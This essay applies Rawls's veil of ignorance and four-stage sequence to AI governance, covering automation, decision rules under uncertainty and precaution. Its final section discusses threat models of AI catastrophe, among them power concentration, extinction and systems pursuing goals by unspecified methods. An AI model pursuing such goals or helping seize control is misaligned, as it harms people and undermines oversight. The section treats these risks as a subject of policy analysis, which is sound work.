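Rawls's other model is a sequence of four stages. In the original position, the parties choose the principles of justice. Then, as delegates to a constitutional convention, they design the powers of government and the basic rights of citizens. Next, legislators make laws and economic policies. Finally, judges and officials apply the rules to particular cases, and citizens follow them. Decisions at each stage must be consistent with those made earlier, although Rawls allows people to move back and forth between the constitution and the laws to find the best combination.

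Rawls lifts the veil in stages. Delegates to the convention learn their society's resources, economic development and political culture, but still know nothing about themselves. Legislators can use the full range of economic and social facts. At the last stage, everyone may know everything. Rawls holds that people at each stage should have the information they need to apply the principles intelligently, but none that is likely to bias them or set them against one another.

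This sequence can be adapted to AI:

| Stage in Rawls | Counterpart for AI | What the choosers know about capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | General principles | Scientific laws, and the range of what AI might be able to do |
| Constitutional convention | Statutes and company charters | What AI can do now, what it costs, and how many organisations can build it |
| Legislature | Written rules for a model's behaviour | How a particular model performs, how people use it, and how it fails |
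| Judges, officials and citizens | Single decisions | Everything relevant to the case |

The parties might start with the principle that people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. A statute could then require courts and welfare offices to offer a human review, and a company's charter could let an independent board delay a release. The rules for a particular model might require it to tell people about the review when it rejects their claim. In a single case, an official who knows all the details would decide whether the claimant deserves a review.

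The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an employer needs to know an applicant's skills and reliability to make a fair employment contract, but that these facts may be irrelevant to other fair agreements. This comparison helps explain why people need different facts at different stages. A court buying software needs to know its error rate, but parties choosing principles of justice usually do not.

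The sequence also lets people at a later stage use the facts about misconduct that the parties are better off not knowing. Rawls's delegates know what political tactics people will find it rational to use, so the people who write AI statutes can plan for developers who hide failed tests.

This adaptation departs from Rawls, who leaves statutes to the legislature. Here statutes belong with company charters, because both determine who may write the rules for a model and who may check them. *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (Westerstrand, 2025) uses Rawls's idea of the basic institutions of society to examine the effects of digital systems, and argues that regulation alone cannot deal with the power of the companies that provide them. If that is right, how a company governs itself is also a question of justice, which is a reason to put its charter on a level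 with public law.

Events have not followed Rawls's order either. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its Claude models should behave, in January 2026, before anyone had agreed on principles of justice for AI. Companies' rules often come before statutes on the same subject. One can still use the sequence to judge such rules afterwards, by asking whether they fit principles the parties would have chosen with less information.

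The rest of the veil is harder to keep in place. Rawls's legislators know a great deal about their society but nothing about their own position. The people who write rules for a model usually work for the company that sells it, and they see the test results alongside its sales figures. A designer can ask them to justify each rule without mentioning the company's interests, or let outsiders with the same test results review the rules.

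Staging works best when new capabilities change only how people should apply the principles. The parties at the first stage could then leave the figures for October 2026 to legislators. But some capabilities might undermine the assumptions behind the principles themselves, and the parties would have to know about those from the start.

### If AI could do most of the work

The one thing Rawls's parties know about their own society is that the circumstances of justice hold there, meaning the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary. Many people live in one territory. Their abilities are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and each is vulnerable to attack. They have different aims and make conflicting claims. Goods are moderately scarce, so cooperation is worthwhile but cannot satisfy everybody. Rawls took this account from David Hume. He thought that without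 these conditions there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be none for physical courage without threats to life and limb.

A designer who tells the parties that the circumstances of justice hold also tells them something about AI. They can infer that it has not made goods unlimited and that nobody has used it to gain power over everyone else. Hiding AI's capabilities is therefore less neutral than it seems. If AI could bring about either result, the parties would be relying on an assumption that might be false.

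The assumption of moderate scarcity is probably safe. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper in economics, argues that cheap production does not by itself lead to abundance. When machines make something cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that automation frees few resources for other uses. If it does free resources, people can spend more on what remains scarce, and its owners collect higher rents. How well a person does therefore depends on both income and ownership, and on whether the same people have most of both. The paper tests its model with simulations, not data from real economies, but the mechanism is plausible. If software made legal advice and films almost free, flats near the sea would still be scarce and their prices might well rise, so people would still need principles for sharing what there is.

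The effect on cooperation is less clear. Rawls describes society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, and the difference principle governs how people share the benefits. If machines did most of the work, many people would contribute little to production. Someone who thinks people earn their share by contributing could conclude that the difference principle would no longer protect those who contribute little. On this view, the owners of the machines might owe the unemployed charity but not justice.

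Rawls's later work offers some support for this view. He suggested counting leisure as a primary good, so that people who surf all day have to support themselves. But this is reasonable only if there is useful work the surfers could do. If there is none, they aren't leaving their share of it to others, and the argument gives no reason to reduce their income.

Rawls's main argument for the difference principle applies as well to wealth that machines produce as to wealth that people produce, because he does not mention work in it. The parties begin with an equal division, because none of them can expect more than an equal share and none has a reason to accept less. They then permit inequalities that make everyone better off than under equality, and those who gain least have, "so to speak, a veto". The owners may reply that the machines are theirs, but their ownership depends on laws of property,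 which have to be judged by the principles of justice.

The difference principle might permit less inequality in an automated economy. Suppose ten people would each have 10 units of income under equal pay. If one of them, an engineer, is paid 30 units to work harder, production rises enough for the other nine to have 15 each. The difference principle permits the higher pay, because the worst-off have 15 instead of 10. If a machine could do the engineer's work at no cost, total production would still be 165 units (30 plus nine times 15), but nobody would need an incentive to produce it. All ten people could have 16.5 units, so the engineer's extra income would no longer help the worst-off and the principle would forbid it. In reality, somebody has to build and maintain the machine, and its owners might need a return on their investment. Unequal ownership would then need the justification that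 unequal pay needs now. Altman has proposed taxing capital instead of labour and using the money to give citizens a share of ownership and wealth. The parties could ask whether such a scheme would do more for the worst-off than the alternatives.

People may lose more than income. *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'* points out that most people will spend more of their lives working than doing anything else. Udell argues that Rawls should have counted employment as a primary good, since Rawls recommended that government act as employer of last resort but never built this into his theory. Parties who accepted employment as a primary good would choose a principle of full employment, under which anyone who wanted a job could have one.

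Whether the parties should accept a job guarantee depends partly on what AI can do. When there is useful work to do, a guaranteed job provides income and also shows people that others need them. If machines could do the same work better, the government might have to create jobs that everyone knew were pointless, and these might do little for anyone's self-respect. The parties also cannot assume that work is part of a good life, because they do not know what the people they represent believe about this. Political liberals hold that the state should not rely on one contested view of how to live. Place (2025) notes in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?* that some criticisms of AI in the workplace rest on moral views that political liberals cannot accept as a basis for policy. Place thinks that many of the concerns behind these criticisms can still be expressed in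 terms of the moral powers, which are the capacities for a sense of justice and for forming and pursuing one's own idea of a good life. The parties might therefore protect opportunities to develop and use these capacities, in or outside paid work.

The assumption of rough equality is the most vulnerable. At present, even a powerful government depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A small group with machines that could do all these people's work might not need their consent. The group would then have little selfish reason to accept principles of justice. The parties would still want such principles, because most people would not belong to the group and no party knows whether they represent someone who does.

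The threat is mainly to what Rawls calls stability, the tendency of just institutions to win and keep people's support. Parties who knew that AI could do most work would have to ask whether their principles would survive once the powerful no longer needed anyone else. They would then have a reason to limit the concentration of control over AI while ordinary people still have enough power to enforce the limits. Parties who knew only today's capabilities, or who took rough equality for granted, could easily miss this reason.

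Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider whether some AI systems might become persons to whom we owe justice. They think present systems lack the two moral powers, but that developers may soon be able to build systems that have them. Such a system could survive indefinitely, and it could copy itself and merge with its copies, which would make it unclear how many votes it should have. It would need electricity and computation instead of food and shelter, and it might not need to cooperate with humans. The parties might struggle to represent it, because they have to understand what each position is like to judge whether its occupant could accept the principles.

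The authors conclude that Rawls's two principles probably could not govern such a society unchanged. Drawing on G. A. Cohen, they suggest returning to deeper convictions about fairness, equality and freedom and asking what those convictions require given the new facts. Nobody can do this in detail yet, and the parties do not have to. But if the parties know such systems are possible, they can agree that nobody should build one until society has decided whether to create such persons and what it would owe them.

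## Whether the parties know the odds of each position

Parties who know what AI can do may still not know how likely they are to gain or lose by it. In the earlier comparison, nine people in ten live at level 100 under A and the tenth at level 10, while everyone lives at level 60 under B. If q is the chance of ending up at level 10, the expected utility of A is 100 − 90q, which is more than 60 if q is below 4/9, or about 44%. A party who knows that q is one in ten can therefore choose A with some confidence, but a party who does not know q cannot calculate A's expected utility.

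Hiding the odds removes the usual argument for A but does not make B the better choice, so the parties need another way to decide.

### Harsanyi's argument for the average

Harsanyi imagines someone comparing arrangements for a society of n people. Call the first person's well-being under one arrangement u₁, the second person's u₂, and so on up to uₙ. The chooser has an equal chance of being any of these people, so the probability of each place is 1/n. The expected utility of the arrangement is:

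(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (1/n)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

The right-hand side is the average well-being across all the people. A chooser who maximises expected utility therefore prefers the arrangement with the highest average, even though the chooser cares only about their own prospects.

Critics accept the algebra but question its inputs. The chooser has to measure everyone's well-being on one scale. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* points out that in a later version of the argument, Harsanyi also asks the chooser to imagine having each person's aims and tastes. Rawls thought that parties who do not know anyone's idea of a good life could not do this, so he had them compare shares of primary goods.

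Amartya Sen raised a different problem. In decision theory, utilities are numbers that represent which gambles a person would accept. They need not measure how well the person's life goes, so their average might not be average well-being.

The equal chances also need a defence. One defence is the principle of insufficient reason, by which a chooser with no reason to think one outcome likelier than another should treat them as equally likely. On this view, hiding the odds achieves nothing, because the parties will put 1/n back in. But going from no information to a precise probability, and staking one's whole life on it, is a bold step. The other defence is moral. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), follows Harsanyi in treating equal chances as a way to give everyone's interests the same weight. On this reading, 1/n doesn't represent the chooser's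 evidence, so a lack of evidence is no objection to it.

### Rawls's argument from maximin

Rawls did not think that people should usually choose by maximin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it rational under three conditions:

1. The chooser has no basis for estimating probabilities, or only a very insecure one.
2. The chooser cares relatively little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin secures.
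3. All the other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Rawls argued that the choice between his two principles and the principle of utility meets all three. The veil hides the odds. His principles guarantee everyone basic liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate social minimum. These are enough for people to live by their convictions and pursue most of the aims they might have, so they have less need for more. The principle of utility guarantees none of this. It would require suppressing a small religion if that raised average well-being, and a party might represent one of the believers. Rawls thought that anyone willing to gamble with freedom of conscience for uncertain gains did not understand what it is to have serious convictions.

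Harsanyi replied that maximin is irrational, since someone who always followed it could never cross a road. Rawls himself gave an example of how badly it can go wrong. If one lottery pays either 0 or 1,000 and another pays either 0.001 or 1, maximin recommends the second because its worst outcome is a thousandth of a unit better. This would be foolish in most circumstances, but the Stanford entry adds that it would be sensible for someone who needed that thousandth to stay alive. Rawls believed the parties are in a similar situation, because they cannot choose again if things go badly.

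This does not make the parties unusually timid. Many people who enjoy risk still insure their homes. Even a party who knew their client loved gambling would have reason to protect the client's liberties, since someone born into a repressive society might never get the chance to gamble.

Rawls later said that ignorance of the odds plays only a minor role in the argument and that the other two conditions are the crucial ones. If he is right, parties who learned the odds should still reject the principle of utility. But the third condition fails when the alternative is a less extreme, mixed view that first guarantees the basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and then maximises average well-being. People could live with the worst outcome under that view. The Stanford entry concludes that maximin is not a rational rule for this comparison, and that Rawls needed other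 arguments for the difference principle. Hiding the odds and adopting maximin therefore gives the parties a strong case for a guaranteed minimum, but not for making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

### Parfit's objection

The veil is supposed to stop people from favouring themselves. Derek Parfit, whom Kurtulmuş quotes, objected that it can do this without hiding the odds. Someone who knows they have an equal chance of being anyone can no more favour themselves than someone who has no idea of their chances. Thomas Nagel had made the same point in 1973. Unless Rawls has some other reason to hide the odds, he seems to have chosen his veil for the principles it produces.

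Rawls had another reason for keeping the odds from the parties, even though he accepted that they could know considerably more and still be impartial. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, the philosopher Paul Weithman explains that Rawls wanted principles that apply to people simply as free and equal persons, whatever the history and circumstances of their society. The odds of being poor depend on those circumstances, because a society's culture, economy and technology affect how many people will be poor.

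This is a good reason to hide the size of each social class. It is less clearly a reason to hide that each person's place is equally likely, since that is not a fact about any particular society. Rawls could therefore accept much of Parfit's point and let the parties know that each place is equally likely, because without the class sizes they still could not work out their odds of belonging to each class.

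### The argument from continuity

Kurtulmuş replies that even if the parties know they have an equal chance of being anyone, and know how developed their society's economy is, they still face a choice under uncertainty.

The argument depends on the continuity axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. The axiom applies to any three outcomes where a is better than b and b is better than c. Under the axiom, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a gamble with chance p of a and chance 1 − p of c is better than having b for certain. So a small enough chance of c is worth taking to get a instead of b, however bad c is.

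Suppose a is winning $1,000, b is winning $10 and c is being killed. Many people would refuse any risk of death for an extra $990. The economist David Kreps replied that most of them would drive five miles to collect $1,000 instead of taking $10 on the spot, although driving slightly increases the risk of a fatal accident. Kurtulmuş answers that people have to take some risks to earn a living and do anything worthwhile, and that it is reasonable to take them. But people who can already do these things may reasonably refuse to risk their lives for extra money.

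Kurtulmuş thinks this applies especially to whole lives, which are what the parties choose between. In some lives a person can carry out projects and form close relationships, and in others they can't. No gain in income would justify a risk, however small, of falling from the first kind of life into the second.

The parties cannot draw an exact line between the two kinds of life, because the words for a worthwhile life are vague, just as there is no exact day on which someone stops being a child. Philosophers have used this vagueness to build puzzling sequences of comparisons. One death seems less bad than a large enough number of mutilations, which seem less bad than a larger number of slightly milder injuries. After enough steps, these comparisons imply that one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches, which few people believe. Each step looks acceptable because nobody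 can point to the one where the comparison goes wrong.

To show how this produces uncertainty, Kurtulmuş describes a patient who will die without a drug and does not know exactly how much of it is needed. The patient can pay for the drug only by entering one of three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| First | £60, £50 or £40 |
| Second | £80, £80 or £10 |
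| Third | £110, £30 or £10 |

If the necessary dose costs £35, the first lottery is certain to pay for it. If it costs £70, the second lottery gives the best chance, and if it costs £100, only the third could pay for it. The patient knows the odds of every prize but not which lottery is most likely to save their life. Similarly, the parties may know their chances of receiving each share of primary goods without knowing which shares are enough for a worthwhile life.

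The argument assumes that probabilities are more than a person's degrees of confidence. Someone who rejects this assumption could assign probabilities to where the line falls and keep calculating. Kurtulmuş also does not try to show that the parties should use maximin, so the argument leaves them under uncertainty without a rule for choosing.

Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, agrees that continuity is central to the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi, and that rejecting it is the most natural reply for a follower of Rawls. But Daskal argues that this reply does not save the difference principle and at best supports part of Rawls's first principle, which covers basic liberties.

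Suppose the line falls at level 40. If one arrangement puts everyone at 60, and another puts nine people in ten at 100 and the tenth at 50, nobody is below the line in either. The line then gives the parties no reason to prefer the first arrangement, but the difference principle does, if these levels stand for shares of primary goods. The line can also conflict with maximin when some people must fall below it. Suppose one policy leaves one person in a hundred at level 5, and another leaves ten in a hundred at level 20. Parties following maximin would choose the second policy. Parties who mainly want to avoid falling below the line would choose the first, but they would need to know the odds to do so.

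Daskal doubts that such lines are common. People who take a painkiller for a mild headache accept a tiny risk to their most important projects, which seems sensible if the risk is small enough.

### Buchak's middle way

Buchak accepts equal chances but rejects the assumption that a rational person must maximise expected utility. In her view, people may also differ in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities. To apply her rule, put the possible outcomes in order from the lowest value, u₁, to the highest, uₘ. The value of the gamble is:

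u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₘ)(uₘ − uₘ₋₁)

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The chooser is sure of getting at least the lowest value, so it counts in full. Each step up is weighted by r, the chooser's risk function, which turns the probability of getting at least that much into a number between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the rule gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1, only the lowest value counts, and the rule becomes maximin. A cautious person falls between the two, for example with r(p) = p².

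Buchak compares two policies. Under policy X, 20% of people are scraping by at level 1, 50% are at level 4, 29% at level 6 and 1% at level 7. Under policy Y, everyone is at level 4. The chance of reaching at least level 4 under X is 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The chances of reaching levels 6 and 7 are 0.3 and 0.01, which square to 0.09 and 0.0001. The value of X is therefore 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001, and the parties prefer Y. Applying the same rules to arrangements A and B gives a different pattern:

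| Rule | A or B | X or Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A (91 against 60) | X (4.01 against 4) |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | A (82.9 against 60) | Y (4 against 3.1) |
| Maximin | B (60 against 10) | Y (4 against 1) |

If the parties use a cautious risk function, they give extra weight to the worst-off but still accept some loss to them when others gain enough. Buchak calls the resulting principle relative prioritarianism. Parties who know the odds therefore do not have to choose average utilitarianism.

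The parties still need a reason to be cautious, and Buchak finds one in how people decide for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt their shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat cures a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice does nothing for a spasm and slightly relieves a pulled muscle. You might reasonably risk heat on your own shoulder, but you should put ice on theirs unless you know they would take the risk. Buchak concludes that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we do not know, we should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Rawls's parties are in this position because each acts as a trustee for a stranger.

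Buchak admits that nobody can say exactly how cautious a person can reasonably be, and this is the proposal's weakness. The parties choose A over B if r(p) = p², but if r(p) = p⁶, the value of A falls to about 57.8 and they choose B. A designer who adopts Buchak's rule therefore has to defend a particular risk function, and could pick one because it leads to the principle they already prefer.

### Weithman's reply

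Weithman disputes the assumption that the parties know the odds. To use Buchak's rule, they have to know which social positions would exist under every principle on the list, and how many people would occupy each. Suppose they are considering average utilitarianism. A society needs firefighters, doctors and teachers, and the wages that attract enough of them depend on how much people value leisure and how they feel about what others earn. Wages also depend on who has the power to set them. Weithman doubts that anyone could predict the size of each class, even with detailed knowledge of the society.

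Buchak had anticipated the objection in a 2023 article. She imagines researchers discovering laws of human behaviour which show that a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of two lower classes. Knowing this would not help anyone favour themselves, so she sees no reason to hide it from the parties.

Weithman replies that any such laws would hold only under certain cultural, economic and technological conditions. Parties who relied on them would be choosing principles for only one kind of society, and those principles could not be used to criticise the conditions that produced the classes. For example, if a class is large because employers have too much power over wages, parties who choose a principle based on the size of that class take the employers' power for granted.

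This is a serious objection to using Buchak's rule for the most general principles of justice. It is less convincing as a defence of maximin. Maximin requires less information about society, but a party using it still has to know how badly off the worst-off would be under each principle, which depends on many of the same conditions. Weithman also allows that Buchak's approach may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources, where people need facts about a particular society. Many rules for AI are of this narrower kind.

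### Arguments that do not depend on the odds

Rawls had other arguments for his principles, which would still apply if the parties knew the odds exactly.

One of them concerns what he called the strains of commitment. The parties must make their agreement in good faith, so each must believe that the person they represent could willingly live by the principles in any position, since nobody can renegotiate later. Suppose a principle gives each person a 1% chance of a life without basic rights so that everyone else can be slightly richer. The gamble might have a high expected utility, but a party could not honestly promise that someone who lost it would go on supporting the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that very few people could give up their prospects without resentment so that others who already have more can gain.

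Under Rawls's principles, people who are better off also have to accept giving up gains they could have had. Rawls thought this was easier for them, since they remain more fortunate. Buchak agrees up to a point. In her example, the better-off might accept losing 20 units so that the worse-off can gain 10, but they would find it much harder to accept losing 2,000 units for the same gain.

Another argument depends on publicity, the requirement that everyone in the society know which principles govern it and why. Under the principle of utility, the worst-off would know that their society had deliberately left them with less because this made others happier. Rawls expected them to resent this and to lose some of their self-respect. Utilitarians reply that education could teach people to accept sacrifices for the general good, just as religions have for centuries taught people to accept limits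 on their freedom. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, suggested that it might even be better if only a few people knew the principle. Rawls's parties could not agree to this because of the publicity requirement.

Rawls also appealed to reciprocity. People tend to become attached to institutions that look after their interests, and to resent those that exploit them. Under the difference principle, the better-off do not gain at the expense of those who have less, so everyone has a reason to support the arrangement. Reciprocity supports the difference principle more directly than maximin does, because a mixed view with a guaranteed minimum would still let the better-off gain while the worst-off lost, as long as nobody fell below the minimum.

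All three arguments rely on general facts about psychology, which the parties are allowed to know, so they are only as strong as their psychological claims. People would probably resent losing their basic rights for the benefit of others. It is less certain that people with secure rights and a decent income would resent an economy that could have given them somewhat more. Daskal suspects that Rawls's psychological claim about such a society may be wrong, and argues that even if it is right, it does not establish the difference principle.

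### Error rates and the veil of uncertainty

Parties who do not know the odds cannot choose between AI systems that make the same kinds of mistakes at different rates, as with the fraud software discussed earlier. Maximin does not help, because it compares only the worst outcome under each system. Suppose one system for deciding insurance claims wrongly refuses a hundred valid claims for every false claim it wrongly approves, and another does the reverse. The worst outcome under both is that someone with a valid claim gets nothing, so maximin ranks them equally.

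Maximin could even lead the parties to reject insurance. Someone who pays a premium of £500, suffers a loss of £100,000 and has their claim wrongly refused ends up £100,500 poorer. Without insurance they would have lost only £100,000. As long as the system sometimes makes this mistake, the worst position with insurance is worse than the worst position without it. The natural response is to compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will have a loss, but this requires telling the parties how often losses and mistakes occur.

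The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a situation that allows this in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined people choosing the rules their society will use to make collective decisions. Nobody can predict which later decisions will go their way, so they assume that they will sometimes win and sometimes lose. Self-interest then leads them to choose rules that work well for a person over the whole series of decisions. Writers often call this the veil of uncertainty. The name is unfortunate, because "uncertainty" usually means that the probabilities are unknown, while people behind this veil may know the probabilities without knowing how any particular decision will affect them.

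The veil of uncertainty suits many decisions about AI. A customer choosing how an insurer's software should treat claims could know both error rates without knowing whether they will ever have a valid claim refused. If the stakes are low and the insurer can change the system later, the customer has little reason to use maximin. But Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning assumes that good and bad luck are spread across people. If a system regularly fails people with an uncommon disability, the same people will lose each time, and they cannot expect later decisions to make up for their losses. The parties should know the error rates for each group as well as the overall rates, but not which group they belong to.

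A designer can combine the two veils in three ways:

| Approach | General principles for AI | Choices about particular systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limited use | Hide the odds | Do not use a veil |
| Different veils | Hide the odds | Reveal the odds |
| One veil | Reveal the odds | Reveal the odds |

The limited approach stays closest to Rawls, who designed the original position for the basic institutions of society. It would cover decisions such as an international convention or a national law on AI, but it does not help the engineers and managers who make most of the decisions that affect people directly. Using one veil throughout is simpler, and someone convinced by Parfit may see no reason to do anything else. However, the parties would then choose general principles based on how AI happens to affect people in one society, which Weithman warns against.

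Using different veils seems best for most purposes. It fits Rawls's four-stage sequence, in which people learn more as their decisions become more specific, and lets people use error rates when choosing between them. The designer still has to decide what counts as a general principle. A legal limit on wrongful refusals is general in that it applies to every insurer, but nobody can set it sensibly without knowing what error rates are achievable and what reducing them would cost. The parties could agree, without any figures, that people with valid claims should have strong protection against wrongful refusal, and leave the limit to legislators who know the rates.

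## Whether the parties know about catastrophic risk

An AI catastrophe here means an outcome that is irreversible and very bad for most or all people, such as human extinction or permanent rule by a small group that controls the machines. Legislators can count how often an insurer's software refuses valid claims, but nobody can find the odds of a catastrophe by counting, because none has happened yet and the first might leave no survivors.

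The designer also has to decide which kinds of catastrophe to describe to the parties. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, in which one abrupt event leads to disaster, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up over time. Parties who know only about decisive risks would concentrate on the release of very capable models. If they also know about accumulative risks, they might worry about power grids, courts and armies coming to depend on the same few systems, even if no single release looks dangerous.

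### Nothing, a possibility or the odds

Suppose the parties are choosing between two policies for the most capable AI systems. Under the slow policy, developers must show that a system is safe before they build it, and everyone lives at level 60. Under the fast policy, developers need no such evidence, and everyone lives at level 100 unless a catastrophe leaves everyone at 0.

Parties who do not know that AI could cause a catastrophe will choose the fast policy. Even maximin, the most cautious decision rule, leads them to take this risk, because the worst outcome they know of is 100. They would then turn to other questions, such as how to share the gains.

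If the parties know that a catastrophe is possible but not how likely it is, they would choose the slow policy under maximin. They would favour a precautionary principle, which means acting against a grave threat before its probability is known. But maximin is often a bad rule, so they need a reason to use it here.

If the parties know that the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected utility of the fast policy is 100(1 − p), which is more than 60 if p is below 40%. With Buchak's rule and r(x) = x², the limit falls to about 23%. Parties who know the odds would therefore favour a principle that permits some risk in return for large enough benefits. Most people would be appalled by a 39% chance of killing everybody, whatever the reward. That may be a reason to doubt expected utility, or that a scale from 0 to 100 captures how bad extinction would be. The calculation also leaves out people not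 yet born.

Knowing about catastrophic risk could affect principles that have nothing to do with AI. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that Rawls's parties would care greatly about reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimizes this risk, and conclude that the parties have reason to reject Rawls's guarantee of equal political liberty. But doubts about democracy are not evidence that another system would be safer. An unaccountable government could itself cause one of the catastrophes the parties fear, so they should want strong evidence before giving up equal political liberty.

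### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

Governments accepted a precautionary approach to the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger because it calls for precautions and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that such statements leave open how serious and how plausible a threat has to be.

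The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed an answer in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He started from maximin, which people often associate with precaution. But maximin can be foolish, as Rawls's example of the two lotteries shows.

Gardiner's solution was to use maximin only when Rawls's three conditions hold: the odds are unreliable, there is little to gain above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. He added that these outcomes must be "realistic", so that maximin applies only to credible threats.

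He defended this principle by showing that it fits cases in which people already think precaution is reasonable, such as buying insurance. Climate change is a better example than insurance, because insurers know the odds of a house fire fairly well. Gardiner (2004) argued that some of the predicted outcomes of climate change are catastrophic and that nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes. Estimates at the time put the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Gardiner quotes, calculated that with such a loss American income per head would double by 2062 instead of 2060, which is a short delay if the alternative might be a catastrophe.

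Gardiner thinks people who oppose precautions against climate change often dispute whether the conditions for applying his principle hold, and could accept the principle itself. The same may be true of AI. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and someone who expects it mainly to improve advertising might both accept Gardiner's principle but disagree about whether to slow AI down.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but finds it attractive in four situations. In three of them, the worst case is fairly likely, or so bad that even a tiny chance of it matters, or more likely than an outcome that is merely bad. Regulators in these situations may be able to justify eliminating the worst case by comparing expected costs and benefits in the usual way. They need maximin itself only in the fourth, when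 they cannot assign probabilities. So parties who know the odds may be able to justify precaution without Gardiner's principle.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) object in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that Rawls's conditions belong to a thought experiment, where the options are well defined and the author can stipulate what the parties do not know. Outside the thought experiment, nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free energy system would look like, voters may replace a government that tries to build one, and polluting industries may move abroad.

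A veil of ignorance for AI is also a thought experiment, so this objection is weaker against it. But the designer still has to describe the options accurately. "Slowing AI down" could mean a treaty that every country obeys, or a law that one country passes while its rivals speed up. If only the law is achievable, parties who think they are choosing the treaty will underestimate the dangers of precaution.

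### McKinnon's arguments from justice

Catriona McKinnon gave two arguments that precaution against a climate catastrophe is a matter of justice. Both compare two worst cases, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people spend money on precautions that turn out to have been pointless, when it could have done good elsewhere. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and the climate changes so much that survival becomes very difficult or impossible. McKinnon assumes that this second case is scientifically plausible but that nobody can say how probable it is.

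Her "playing safe" argument applies Rawls's concern for the worst-off group across generations as well as within them. That group would be far worse off in Methane Nightmare than in Unnecessary Expenditure. Since a just distribution takes priority over greater total benefits, people may not risk Methane Nightmare to save money.

McKinnon's "unbearable strains of commitment" argument does not depend on a particular view of fair distribution. She holds that we should not impose conditions on later generations that we could not accept ourselves and that would make justice impossible. Methane Nightmare would impose such conditions, but Unnecessary Expenditure would not.

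Both arguments depend on the worst case of precaution being fairly mild, which is less certain for AI. If a delay turns out to be unnecessary, some people may die of diseases that a more capable system would have helped to cure. This makes precaution harder to justify by maximin, which ignores how many people are in the worst position. Someone who dies at 30 because there was no cure may be as badly off as someone who dies at 30 in a catastrophe. McKinnon could reply that Rawls compares broad social groups rather than the unluckiest individuals, and that even the worst-off group in a society that delays AI would still have a future, which no group would have after an extinction.

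The argument from strains of commitment applies well to a catastrophe that people survive. If a small group controlled machines that made everyone else's cooperation unnecessary, the others could hardly be expected to support that group's institutions. The argument is harder to apply to extinction because nobody would be left to live under the result, so it has to be about whether people could accept being exposed to the risk beforehand. It is also unpersuasive if the precaution could undermine justice too. For example, a worldwide ban on advanced AI might require inspectors with access to every large computer, and it might be impossible to control them.

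### Does AI meet the conditions?

A designer who wants the parties to rely on Gardiner's principle has to check whether the decision meets each of its conditions. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, suggests judging whether a possibility is realistic by asking whether researchers understand the mechanism, whether independent evidence supports it, how far experts agree, and whether anything similar has happened before. The fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health does not count as realistic because it has no credible scientific basis.

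An AI catastrophe has a fairly plausible mechanism. Systems trained by trial and error can pursue goals by methods that nobody specified, and Mythos Preview could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. However, machines have never taken power from people before. The possibility seems realistic enough to mention to the parties, although the evidence for it is less direct than for dangerous climate change.

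The odds are also unreliable enough to meet Gardiner's condition. *‘We simply do not know’* mentions AI and climate change as dangers that some people regard as catastrophic and uncertain. Hopster notes a tension here, because anyone with enough evidence to call a possibility realistic can also give it a rough probability. Gardiner's condition therefore makes more sense if it means that the probabilities are too unreliable to calculate with. The chance that a treaty or national law on AI will prevent a catastrophe is that uncertain.

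Such major decisions could also have unacceptable outcomes, but most decisions about AI could not. If a film recommendation turns out badly, the viewer can stop watching. Recommendation software that never took a risk would keep suggesting impressionist museums to someone who had already visited ten. The parties should limit a precautionary principle to decisions that could contribute to a catastrophe, or it will obstruct many harmless ones.

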